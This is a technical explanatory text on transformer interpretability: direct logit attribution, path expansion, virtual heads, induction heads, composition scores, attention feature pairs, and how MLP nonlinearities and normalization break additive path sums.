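Direct logit attribution groups paths by their last component. The embedding's 0, head 1's 0.4 and head 2's 2.3 add up to the correct total of 2.7. But a path through several heads is counted only under the last of them, so heads that do preparatory work for later heads get little credit.

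Direct logit attribution can even credit a head with favoring one answer when the model needs that head to predict another. Head 1's output adds 0.4 to A and 1.6 to B, so by direct logit attribution it favors B by 1.2. If we remove head 1 at both positions and keep head 2's attention frozen at 0.5 and 0.5, only the direct path and head 2's single-head path remain. The logits become (0.5, 1), and the prediction flips from A to B.

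The paths through head 1 explain the reversal. They add 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2 to A and 1.6 to B, so they favor A by 0.6. Removing head 1 therefore lowers A's lead by 0.6, from 0.1 to −0.5. In an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns and no normalization, removing a component always subtracts the summed contributions of the paths through it.

The effects of removing each head separately don't add up to the effect of removing both, because a path through two heads disappears when either one is removed. Removing head 1 lowers A's lead by 0.6, and removing head 2 lowers it by 2.3, but removing both lowers it by only 1.1. The separate effects sum to 2.9 because they count the shared 1.8 twice. We could assign half of the shared amount to each head so that the effects add up, but nothing in the model's computation singles out an equal split.

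The position at which a head writes its output also matters. If we remove head 1 only at the last position, the logits are (1.5, 1) and the model still predicts A. Direct logit attribution at the last position omits head 1's output at the first position, which contributes 1.0 to A through head 2.

### Crediting source tokens

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its direct credit also splits by position. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this split to study how models, mainly Pythia-2.8b, recall facts. They used prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and compared each head's credit from the subject ("The Colosseum") with its credit from the relation ("is in the country of").

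They called a head a subject head if its average credit from the subject was more than ten times that from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Subject heads supply facts about the subject, including ones the prompt didn't ask for. Relation heads raise the scores of many candidates of the right type, such as country names. Mixed heads do both, so a single credit for the whole head would merge its two contributions. The model outputs the right answer because several separate contributions raise that answer's score.

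But the signal at a position can include information from tokens other than the one there. In the two-token model, head 2 reads 2 at A's position and 2.6 at B's, so this method credits the first position with 1.0 and the second with 1.3, which makes B seem to matter more. Path expansion traces the signal back to the embeddings and attributes 1.8 to A and 0.5 to B. The results differ by the 0.8 that head 1 had already carried from A to B's position.

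Chughtai and colleagues warn of this problem. They consider the method mostly sensible for their short prompts but potentially misleading for longer texts, where models may store information on intermediate tokens. The problem also appears in their own results, where mixed heads often favored the correct answer even in the part of their output that came from the relation tokens. The researchers attribute this to information about the subject having spread to those tokens. They tried to separate out this effect but did not study it rigorously.

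One experiment tested whether such hidden dependence mattered for relation heads by using activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from a different prompt. Replacing the outputs of the top relation heads did not reduce performance on average, so these heads seem not to depend on the subject even indirectly. However, preliminary results in larger models showed more variation with the subject.

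Reading attention patterns as explanations can cause the same confusion. Elhage and colleagues argue that this reading works for a head acting in isolation, because the head moves information about the token it attends to. When heads compose, the attended position may hold quite different information.

A component can also write something that a later one removes. The post *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory* examines a case where the removal frees space in the stream for later components. Suppose one head adds 3 to A's logit, and a later head reads this output and subtracts 3. Direct logit attribution assigns 3 to the first head and −3 to the second. In the expansion, the first head has a direct path to the logits worth 3 and a path through the second head worth −3. These cancel, so removing the first head changes nothing, provided no other component reads its output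 before the second head removes it. Removing only the second head would raise A's logit by 3.

### How many paths there are

A model with L attention layers of H heads each has (1 + H)^L paths, not counting those through MLP layers. For GPT-2 small, this is 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13.

Few of these paths are short. A path through exactly k heads uses k of the 12 layers and one of the 12 heads in each, so there are C(12, k) × 12^k such paths.

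| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 11 or 12 | about 1.8 × 10^13 |

More than three quarters of all paths use a head in at least eleven of the twelve layers. Each of these paths includes many routes, because the signal can pass through different token positions. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the signal can reach the last position through a single pair of heads in 524,800 ways, one for each choice of source position and middle position. Multiplying the two attention patterns sums over the middle positions, so they don't have to be listed individually.

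Elhage and colleagues suggested that the large number of head combinations could be useful to the model. The number of heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, the number of two-head combinations in proportion to its square, and the number of three-head combinations in proportion to its cube. An ordinary head has one attention pattern and, in GPT-2 small, 64 dimensions to carry information. Using a whole head is wasteful for a small task such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first or third person. Virtual heads might do such tasks without adding parameters.

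Virtual heads have no weights of their own, so training can't adjust one without affecting others. In GPT-2 small, each head belongs to 132 two-head combinations, one with each head outside its layer. Changing its W_OV alters all of them, as well as its single-head path. The number of virtual heads is therefore a poor guide to how many independent functions they can perform.

The number of paths of a given length is a poor guide to their importance. Long paths vastly outnumber short ones, but Dong and colleagues' small models did much better with only short paths than with only long ones. Many tiny terms could still matter together. If each of the 9,504 two-head combinations added just 0.001 to a logit, the total would be about 9.5. Examining the largest paths one by one could miss this effect.

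### Measuring all paths of one length together

Elhage and colleagues measure the total effect of all paths that pass through a given number of heads by running the ordinary model several times and controlling what its heads read. Computing each term of the expansion individually would be extremely slow, and the time would grow exponentially with the model's depth.

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
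2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. The logits now come from the direct path alone. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The logits now include every path with at most one head. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3. Each further run allows one more head per path.

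In step 2, every head reads only the embeddings, so the saved outputs contain only single-head paths. In step 3, the heads read the embeddings plus those saved outputs, so their new outputs, which are saved for the next run, contain paths with one or two heads. The difference in loss between successive runs is the marginal effect of the paths added in the later run. A 12-layer attention-only model needs 13 runs to cover its 2.3 × 10^13 paths, since the first run gives the loss with all paths included.

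In the two-token model, the method gives these logits:

| Paths included | Logits of A and B | Loss if the next token is A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | (0, 1) | 1.31 |
| Up to one head | (0.9, 2.6) | 1.87 |
| Up to two heads | (2.7, 2.6) | 0.64 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. Here, adding the single-head paths makes the prediction worse, and adding the virtual head then lowers the loss by 1.22. The size of this drop depends on the order in which we add the paths. If we added the virtual head straight after the direct path, the loss would fall by only 0.94, from 1.31 to 0.37. The order matters because path values add up exactly in the logits, but the softmax makes the loss a nonlinear function of the logits.

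In the trained two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the two-head terms had only "a pretty small marginal effect" on the loss. They concluded that researchers trying to understand such models should look first at the direct path and the single-head terms. They then divided the single-head terms by layer and found that the second layer's terms were the main ones to study.

This result measures only the effect of removing V-composition. Every run uses the saved attention patterns, which preserve the effects of earlier heads on later attention. The second-layer heads that mattered most in this model included induction heads, which depend on a first-layer head to determine where they attend. That first-layer head's contribution is already part of the saved patterns, so the head can be essential to the prediction even if all the paths through it add little to the logits. The researchers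 stressed this limit and noted that variants of the algorithm could isolate the other kinds of composition.

They also had evidence from the weights. To measure how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes, they computed

‖W_OV^{h2} W_OV^{h1}‖ / (‖W_OV^{h2}‖ × ‖W_OV^{h1}‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The ratio is 0 if the later head ignores everything the earlier one writes, and it can't exceed 1. For matrices with random orientations in a 768-dimensional stream, it would be about 1/√768, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted such a baseline and reported that most pairs of heads scored well below it. Heads use small parts of a large stream, so they can easily stay out of each other's way.

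In the two-token model, the ratio is 2/2.06, or 0.97, but with only two dimensions, random matrices would have a ratio of about 0.71. The ratio also does not depend on attention. If head 2 attended only to positions where head 1 had read B, the virtual head would contribute nothing, even with a high ratio.

The published diagram of these ratios contained an error because the team's software used a shortcut that is valid for traces and eigenvalues but not for Frobenius norms. The corrected diagram shows more composition, mainly because two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This weakens the original impression that almost no heads interact. The finding about virtual heads is better supported, since the repeated runs measured their effect on the loss directly and the bug affected only the diagram.

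### Virtual heads in larger models

Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to be more important in larger models. The circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in GPT-2 small contains a clear example of a virtual head. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains that duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record at the second that the name is a repeat. Some induction heads write the same kind of signal there. The S-inhibition heads then attend from the final "to" back to the second "John" and copy the signal to the final "to".

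A duplicate-token head and an S-inhibition head thus form a virtual head. Its combined attention pattern runs from "to" through the second "John" to the first, and it carries the information that "John" is repeated. Neither head could do this alone, because the duplicate-token head writes its result at the second "John", not at "to", and the S-inhibition head would have no useful information to copy without that result.

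This virtual head mainly changes the queries of the name mover heads, so that they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". It doesn't have to affect the logits much directly. The repeated-run method would therefore miss most of its importance, because the name movers' saved attention patterns already reflect the changed queries. Virtual heads can be essential to a circuit even if this method finds that two-head paths have only a small effect on the loss.

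*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies the same task in a much smaller model, with only two layers. It uses targeted ablations to separate the effects of earlier heads on a later head's queries, keys and values, since one head's output can enter a later head through more than one of these inputs.

The evidence from larger models consists mostly of such individual circuits, and it doesn't show how much virtual heads contribute to prediction overall. Larger models also have MLP layers between their attention layers, so much of what one head passes to another may go through neurons as well as directly along the stream. Virtual heads are also hard to compare with each other. Elhage and colleagues point out that normalization rescales the stream at every layer, so paths through different layers are scaled by different factors.

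## Paths that decide where a head attends

Freezing the attention patterns makes the logits an exact sum of path values, but it doesn't explain the patterns. In the two-token model, for example, the table of paths doesn't show why head 2 puts 0.5 of its attention on each position.

This gap limits Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace a prediction through a large model and also freeze attention. Sometimes they show little more than that the model said "Sally" because a head attended to "Sally". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that for many prompts the missing information "renders attribution graphs useless". The remedy is to expand the attention scores in the same way as the logits.

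### Expanding an attention score

A head in the second layer computes its scores from the stream as the first layer left it. Let x_i be the embedding at position i and y_i^h the output of first-layer head h at that position. Then

score of j for i = (x_i + sum over h of y_i^h)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + sum over h of y_j^h) / √d_head

The left bracket supplies the query and the right bracket supplies the key. Multiplying them out gives four kinds of term, shown here without the division by √d_head:

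| Where earlier heads contribute | Form of each term | Number of terms with 12 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | x_iᵀ W_QK x_j | 1 |
| Query side only | (y_i^h)ᵀ W_QK x_j | 12 |
| Key side only | x_iᵀ W_QK y_j^h | 12 |
| Both sides | (y_i^h)ᵀ W_QK y_j^h′ | 144 |

Each of the 12 heads in the second layer has its own 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Two heads are linked by Q-composition when the earlier one contributes to the later one's query, and by K-composition when it contributes to the later one's key.

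An earlier head's output at j is itself a weighted sum over positions, so a key-side term splits further into

sum over k of A^h_jk x_iᵀ W_QK W_OV^h x_k

The later head can therefore attend to position j because of a token at some other position k. Elhage and colleagues write every term in the form A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q and A_k describe how earlier heads moved information on the query and key sides, respectively, and W is a table with a score for each pair of tokens. For a key-side term, A_q is the identity, A_k is A^h, and W is W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^h W_E.

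Each path in the logit expansion starts from one token, whereas each term here depends on two, a query token and a key token. If a match between them contributes 4, neither token contributes anything without the other, so there is no natural way to divide the 4 between them.

The expansion also takes the first layer's patterns as given. In a deeper model, a third-layer score depends on second-layer patterns, which have expansions of their own, so explaining it fully requires working backward one layer at a time. The number of terms quickly becomes unmanageable. In an attention-only model with the 12 layers and 12 heads of GPT-2 small, 13^11 paths reach each side of a last-layer score, so a single score has about 3.2 × 10^24 terms.

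### How an induction head finds its target

Induction heads are the best-understood product of K-composition. They attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copy it. Given "A B C A", such a head attends from the last A to B and raises B's logit.

A virtual attention head can't make the forward step from the first A to B. K-composition avoids this step because a previous-token head in the first layer has already moved information from the first A to B's position, where the induction head can use it.

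To put numbers on this, we need a wider stream than that of the two-token model. Let three dimensions hold the current token (A, B or C) and three more hold a tag for the token before it. The previous-token head reads the token at the previous position and writes the matching tag. The induction head's W_QK gives a score of 4, after the division by √d_head, when the query's token matches the key's tag, and 0 otherwise. From the last A, this gives:

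| Position | Token | Tag | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | after A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | after B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | after C | 0 | 0.017 |

The attention weight on B is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95. (The first A gets no tag because nothing precedes it. Real models often put a special token at the start of the text, and an induction head that finds no match can rest its attention there.)

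Of the four kinds of term, only the key-side one is nonzero here. Without it, all four scores are 0 and B gets 0.25 of the attention. Suppose the induction head adds 2 to a token's logit when it attends fully to that token. With the previous-token head in place, it adds about 1.90 to B, 0.07 to A and 0.03 to C. If we remove the previous-token head but keep the attention patterns frozen, these numbers stay the same. If we let the model recompute its attention, the induction head adds 0.5 to B, 0.5 to C and 1.0 to A, which occurs twice. The head now favors A, a change that the frozen expansion does not show.

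Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a trained two-layer model. They tested its induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures this behavior with a "prefix matching score", the average share of a head's attention that goes to that token on random data.

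The weights also provide evidence. If a head matches tokens with tags, the table W in its key-side term should have large positive entries on the diagonal, where each token is paired with itself. In the example, W is 4 times the identity after scaling, so its eigenvalues are all 4. Chris Olah gives the general reason in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The previous-token head turns a feature X into a separate feature prev(X), and the induction head's QK circuit pairs X with prev(X), so the product of the two maps each feature roughly to itself. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both this table and their OV tables.

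Elhage and colleagues considered whether this evidence was circular, since they first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition. But strong composition only means the table is large. It could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, in which case the heads would avoid matching tokens.

Real induction heads are often more elaborate. Some two-layer models have another first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this head helps induction heads match more than one token, through a term that pairs the previous token on the query side with the token two positions back on the key side.

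### When earlier heads build the query

Induction can also work through Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version that starts with a duplicate-token head. On "A B C A", this head attends from the last A to the first and writes the first A's position, 1, into the stream at the last position. A later head uses this information to form a query that matches the key of position 2, where B is. The paper connects this version to a model of how people recall lists.

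The Q-composition version requires position vectors in the stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained have no position vectors in the stream, so they had to use the version with tags. Q-composition also occurs in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers toward "Mary".

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) describes a case where the terms with earlier heads on both the query and key sides dominate. It trains small attention-only diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text before and after them. Every masked position has the same mask-token embedding, so the embedding doesn't specify what an induction head should search for. The query has to come from first-layer heads that copy a neighboring token to the masked position.

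Catruna and Radoi split the induction heads' scores by the source of the query and the source of the key. In all six models, the largest term was the one in which the same first-layer head supplied both. That term ranged from 2.7 to 8.3, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Each model had a head for the previous token and another for the next one. In the two-layer models, repeated text gave a benefit of about 3.5 to 3.9 nats (units of log-probability), and removing either head alone cut it by 1.6 to 2.5 nats. To make the split exact, the researchers had first removed normalization from the models and briefly retrained them, so the result doesn't strictly apply to the original versions.

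### Scores add but attention weights do not

Suppose a second path also adds 4 to B's score, for example because another head writes the same tag. The scores add up to 8, but the attention weight can't exceed 1:

| Score of B | Attention to B | Change in attention per unit of score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Whichever path we add first raises B's attention by 0.70, and the other raises it by only 0.05. With both in place, removing either one lowers attention by only 0.05, so each looks dispensable, but removing both lowers it by 0.75. The expansion correctly attributes 4 points of the score to each path, but it doesn't determine how much of the attention weight each one caused.

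The last column of the table is a gradient, the slope of the attention weight at its current value. Many attribution methods use gradients because they take little computation. For an attention weight a, the slope is a(1 − a), which is close to zero once the head attends almost entirely to one position. At a score of 8, a gradient method would estimate that removing both paths lowers attention by 8 × 0.001 = 0.008, but the true drop is 0.75. As attention concentrates further on one position, the method gives less credit to the paths that cause it. Elhage and colleagues warned in 2021 that gradients could hide the token before the one an induction head attends to, which in this example is the first A.

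*AtP* (2024) found many such misses among queries and keys when using gradients to estimate the effect of changing one part of a model. It fixes them by recomputing the softmax exactly for the changed query or key and using the gradient only for what happens after the attention weight. This takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. However, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that most of the error in such estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds, so correcting one component is only a partial fix.

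Gradients can also vanish when the head is undecided. Let g_k be the effect on a logit of a little more attention to position k, and let s_k be the attention that k receives. The logit's gradient with respect to the score of position j is

s_j × sum over k of s_k (g_j − g_k)

If B appears twice and the head gives each copy half of its attention, then g is the same for both, and the gradient is zero. Lowering one copy's score moves attention to the other copy, which has the same effect on the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and proves that the gradient on a score can be near zero even when the gradient on the attention weight is large.

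Adding the same amount to every position's score doesn't change the attention weights after softmax, so a term in the expansion can be large and still have no effect. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits queries and keys into an average part and a token-specific part, which divides each score into four terms. The two terms with the average key are the same at every position, so softmax cancels them, at least if the head treats all positions alike. The term with the average query and a specific key shows which tokens the head tends to attend to regardless of the current token. The term with both specific parts shows which tokens it attends to more when the current token is a particular one.

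### Measuring composition from the weights

With 169 terms for every second-layer head, researchers need a way to find the pairs of heads worth examining. Elhage and colleagues used composition scores, which extend their ratio for V-composition to queries and keys:

Q-composition: ‖W_QK^{h2}ᵀ W_OV^{h1}‖ / (‖W_QK^{h2}‖ × ‖W_OV^{h1}‖)

K-composition: ‖W_QK^{h2} W_OV^{h1}‖ / (‖W_QK^{h2}‖ × ‖W_OV^{h1}‖)

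In the "A B C A" example, the K-composition score is 0.58, and the Q-composition score is 0 because the induction head reads tags only through its keys. The two heads fit perfectly, but a score of 1 would require both to put all their weight on a single shared direction. They spread it evenly over three, which limits the score to 1/√3. For heads that use 64 directions evenly, complete overlap gives only 0.125, so a score can look low and still be far above the random level of about 0.036.

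The 2021 diagram of these scores for the two-layer model showed only one significant kind of composition, between a single previous-token head and the induction heads. A software shortcut distorted the diagram by reordering the matrices, which can change the Frobenius norm of their product. For example, if A is the column (1, 0) and B is the row [0 1], AB has norm 1 but BA is zero.

For K-composition, the intended quantity was the norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. The software mistakenly moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. According to Olah's correction, the result measured how much the induction head's query draws on the subspace into which the previous-token head had moved information. An induction head matches its query against that information, so the faulty measure responded strongly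 to induction and missed most other composition.

The corrected diagram adds a link to the head that attends to the last several tokens, and the link to the previous-token head is as strong as before. The correction therefore leaves the mechanism for induction intact, but contradicts the claim that this mechanism was the only significant composition in the model.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that a few directions with large weights can dominate even a correctly computed score, and that rescaling the weights can change it. They instead measure how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace another reads from, ignoring the size of the weights. For two 64-dimensional heads, the overlap ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream overlap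 by about 5.3.

In a two-layer attention-only model, the overlap measure identified both previous-token heads as partners of the strongest induction head, while the composition score identified only one. The researchers also ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small and checked whether the top pairs contained heads with known roles in tasks like completing the Mary and John sentence. The overlap measure averaged 0.395 and the composition score averaged 0.265, where 1 is perfect. A quarter of the heads had known roles, so a random ranking would get roughly 0.25.

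The composition score looks nearly useless on average, but it did better for keys (0.352) than for queries (0.227) or values (0.215). The test counts a strong link between two unlabeled heads as a mistake, although such heads may work together on some other task. Overlap also misses connections, such as the known link from duplicate-token heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

A composition score is best used to choose which heads to study, but it can also show when a connection forms. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition through the training of a two-layer model and found that the induction heads' scores with first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads fell in later stages.

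### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Splitting an attention score by heads shows which head supplied the information, but not what the information was. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic split attention scores by features. A feature is a direction in the stream that tends to represent something recognizable, such as "the previous token was Aunt". They found features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to approximate each stream vector as the sum of a few active features and a constant (the bias). The part of the vector that this sum misses is called the error.

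If feature f has direction v_f and is active with strength a_f, substituting these sums for the query and key vectors gives

score = sum over query features f and key features g of a_f a_g v_fᵀ W_QK v_g / √d_head, plus terms with a bias or an error

The method again multiplies out two brackets, now with features in place of heads. In "A B C A", the pair "current token is A" and "previous token was A" would contribute the whole 4. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same formula to split each pair's contribution into a part fixed by the weights, v_fᵀ W_QK v_g / √d_head, and the strengths a_f and a_g, which depend on the prompt.

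To find out which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributed to the effect of one feature on another. The number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. They avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each step passes through at most one head. However, the steps through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and their attributions may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

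One of their prompts mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and stops just after the word "Aunt" appears a second time. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The textbook account of induction explains part of this. Some heads carry "Aunt" from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it becomes a feature for the previous token. But the heads that later attend to "Sally" seem to combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the "name of aunt or uncle" features were removed from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This required removing them in about 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate. When the remaining heads' attention was frozen, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

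The researchers expected the model to answer questions such as whether a banana is yellow by working out the color of a banana and comparing it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads, which they call concordance heads, attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, while discordance heads did so when they clashed. In concordance heads, the pair of banana and yellow features raised the attention score and the pair of banana and red features lowered it, and in discordance heads these effects were reversed. Replacing yellow with red in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

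These interventions make the explanations more credible, because the formula alone would produce a list of pairs for any head on any prompt. The explanations still have gaps. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the model attended to the right option through a "correct answer" feature. The researchers changed the model's answer by moving that feature to another option, but couldn't fully trace how the model had computed the feature, because error terms obscured its inputs.

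In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later found a case of K-composition that could not be seen from the tokens. A head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a" with weight 0.87. The top feature pair was Ivory Coast on the query side and Zambia on the key side. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a". The later head appears to link places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced its attention to "a" to 0.08, while other African countries gave a median of 0.27.

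Several other projects look for a shorter list of pairs. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains separate query and key features and masks out the pairs that don't matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small subspaces that each carry one feature, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes the QK circuit as pairs of trained rank-one pieces of W_Q and W_K. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe a public tool that lists the top feature pairs behind attention in the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

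Feature pairs explain individual attention scores but not the competition between positions. A head may attend to one token mainly because nothing else scored higher, and Kamath and colleagues still had to look for such cases by hand. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the scores depend on information that isn't in the residual stream.

A list of feature pairs for one prompt doesn't establish a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, so that in 1776 it attends from "776" back to "1". The feature pairs were consistent with it doing this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

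## Extending the expansion to MLP layers and normalization

The expansions so far have left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and normalization. Both contain nonlinear steps, so applying them to a sum of inputs generally doesn't give the sum of their outputs for each input. A full model's output therefore can't be written exactly as a sum of path values unless we hold parts of the computation fixed, replace them with simpler ones, or design the model differently.

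### Paths into and out of the neurons

An MLP layer is linear on both sides of its neurons. In a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, and leaving normalization aside for now, the inputs to the neurons are

neuron inputs = Id ⊗ W_in W_E + sum over h of A^h ⊗ (W_in W_OV^h W_E)

This is the one-layer formula for the logits with W_in in place of W_U, so the same methods apply, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A row of W_in W_E lists how much each possible current token raises or lowers one neuron's pre-activation. The same row of W_in W_OV^h W_E lists the effect of each token that head h might attend to.

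On the output side, W_U W_out gives the direct effect of each neuron's activation on every logit. For neurons in the last MLP layer, this is the whole effect. Neurons in earlier layers also affect the logits through later layers, which include nonlinear steps.

Additive inputs limit what a neuron can detect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a unit that should respond whenever two numbers in the prompt add up to 5. If each number contributes its own amount to the unit's input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together. A unit that is active for both correct sums must therefore be active for at least one of the wrong ones. The model needs an intermediate step, and the researchers found one when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some units respond to a last digit of 6 in one number and 9 in the other, and promote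 sums ending in 5.

### Why path outputs stop adding up

We add an MLP layer with a single neuron to the one-layer version of the two-token model. The neuron comes after the head and reads the stream with W_in = [11.5 −1]. It applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and writes with W_out = (1, 0), so its activation is added directly to A's logit.

At the last position, the head has written (0.4, 1.6), all of it from A, and B's embedding is (0, 1). The neuron's input has two parts:

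from the head: 11.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 1.6 = 3

from B's embedding: 11.5 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1

The neuron's output is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, and the logits become (2.4, 2.6). If we applied ReLU to each part separately, we would get 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

A researcher made this error in an online forum when proposing a "residual expansion" that would write any transformer, MLP layers included, as a sum of nonlinear paths from input to output. For an attention layer g and an MLP layer f, this means replacing f(x + g(x)) with f(x) + f(g(x)). Another researcher objected that the step fails when f is nonlinear, and the first agreed and marked the mathematics as wrong.

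Despite this objection, the stream at any point is still the sum of all earlier outputs. We can also still separate the paths into a neuron, meaning that we can change what arrives along one path without changing the others. Removing the head's 3 lowers the neuron's output by 2, and removing the embedding's −1 raises it by 1. These effects of individual paths are well defined, but they add up to 2 − 1 = 1, while the neuron's output is 2. So we can separate paths in any network, but we need linearity to claim that their outputs sum to the model's output.

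### Freezing the gates

One way to restore the sum is to treat the neuron as a gate. ReLU(z) equals g × z, where g is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If we freeze g at the value it took on the prompt, just as we froze the attention patterns, the neuron becomes linear and the path values add up again:

| Path | Adds to logit of A | Adds to logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, from B | 0 | 1 |
| Through the head, from A | 0.4 | 1.6 |
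| Through the neuron, from B | −1 | 0 |
| Through the head and the neuron, from A | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The table is exact for this prompt, but it can wrongly predict the effect of a change. If we remove the head, the frozen neuron outputs −1, whereas the real neuron would output 0 because its input would be negative. If we instead remove the embedding's contribution to the neuron's input, the frozen neuron outputs 3, which is correct because the real gate stays open.

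A path expansion with frozen gates misses more when a gate is closed, because it gives no credit to inputs that suppress a neuron completely. Suppose the head attends to A with weight 0.2 instead of 0.8. It then sends the neuron only 0.75, so the total input is −0.25 and every path through the neuron has the value 0. Yet B's embedding keeps the neuron silent, since without its −1 the neuron would output 0.75.

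For activation functions smoother than ReLU, there is more than one way to divide the output between the head and the embedding. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input z by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases. If the head contributes 3 and the embedding contributes −1, the input is 2, the factor is 0.977 and the output is 1.954. Freezing the factor assigns 2.93 to the head and −0.98 to the embedding. Using GELU's slope at 2, which is 1.085, assigns them 3.26 and −1.09, plus a constant of −0.22 that belongs to neither. Both methods add up to the correct output, and for ReLU they give the same split.

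Gates also multiply the number of paths. If each MLP layer of GPT-2 small counts as one component that a path can use or skip, there are 26^12 paths, or about 9.5 × 10^16. If paths through different neurons count separately, there are about 1.7 × 10^55.

### Freezing the normalization scale

Most of layer normalization fits easily into the expansion. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and we can multiply the learned scale and shift into the neighboring weights. Only the division by the standard deviation depends on the input. It divides the whole vector by one number, so it divides each path value by that number. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat normalization as a variable reweighting of all the paths that pass through it.

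If we freeze the scale, the path values again sum to the logits. But the scale depends on everything in the stream, including the part whose effect we want to know. Take the one-layer two-token model without the neuron and divide its final vector, (0.4, 2.6), by its root mean square, 1.86. (Full layer normalization would reduce any two-dimensional vector to a pair of signs.)

| | Logit of A | Logit of B |
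|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.22 | 1.40 |
| Head removed, scale frozen | 0 | 0.54 |
| Head removed, scale recomputed | 0 | 1.41 |

The head contributes 0.86 to B's logit, but removing it leaves that logit almost unchanged because normalization then scales up the remaining vector. B's lead over A grows from 1.18 to 1.41. The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, since one head usually contributes a much smaller share of the length of a 768-dimensional vector.

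The scales also differ between layers, which makes paths through different layers hard to compare. To avoid this, Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with batch normalization, which can be folded completely into the weights because its mean and variance are fixed once training ends.

### Replacing MLP layers with transcoders

Freezing the gates gives exact path values, but the paths run through neurons, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers would rather trace connections between features, the recognizable directions in the residual stream. But a feature after an MLP layer typically depends on earlier features through many neurons, whose gates change with the input.

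Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate this limitation with an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature on one prompt. A gradient or an intervention can show this effect on that prompt, but not whether English surnames would have had the same effect or whether Polish surnames would have it on other prompts, because the gradient through the MLP layer changes with the input.

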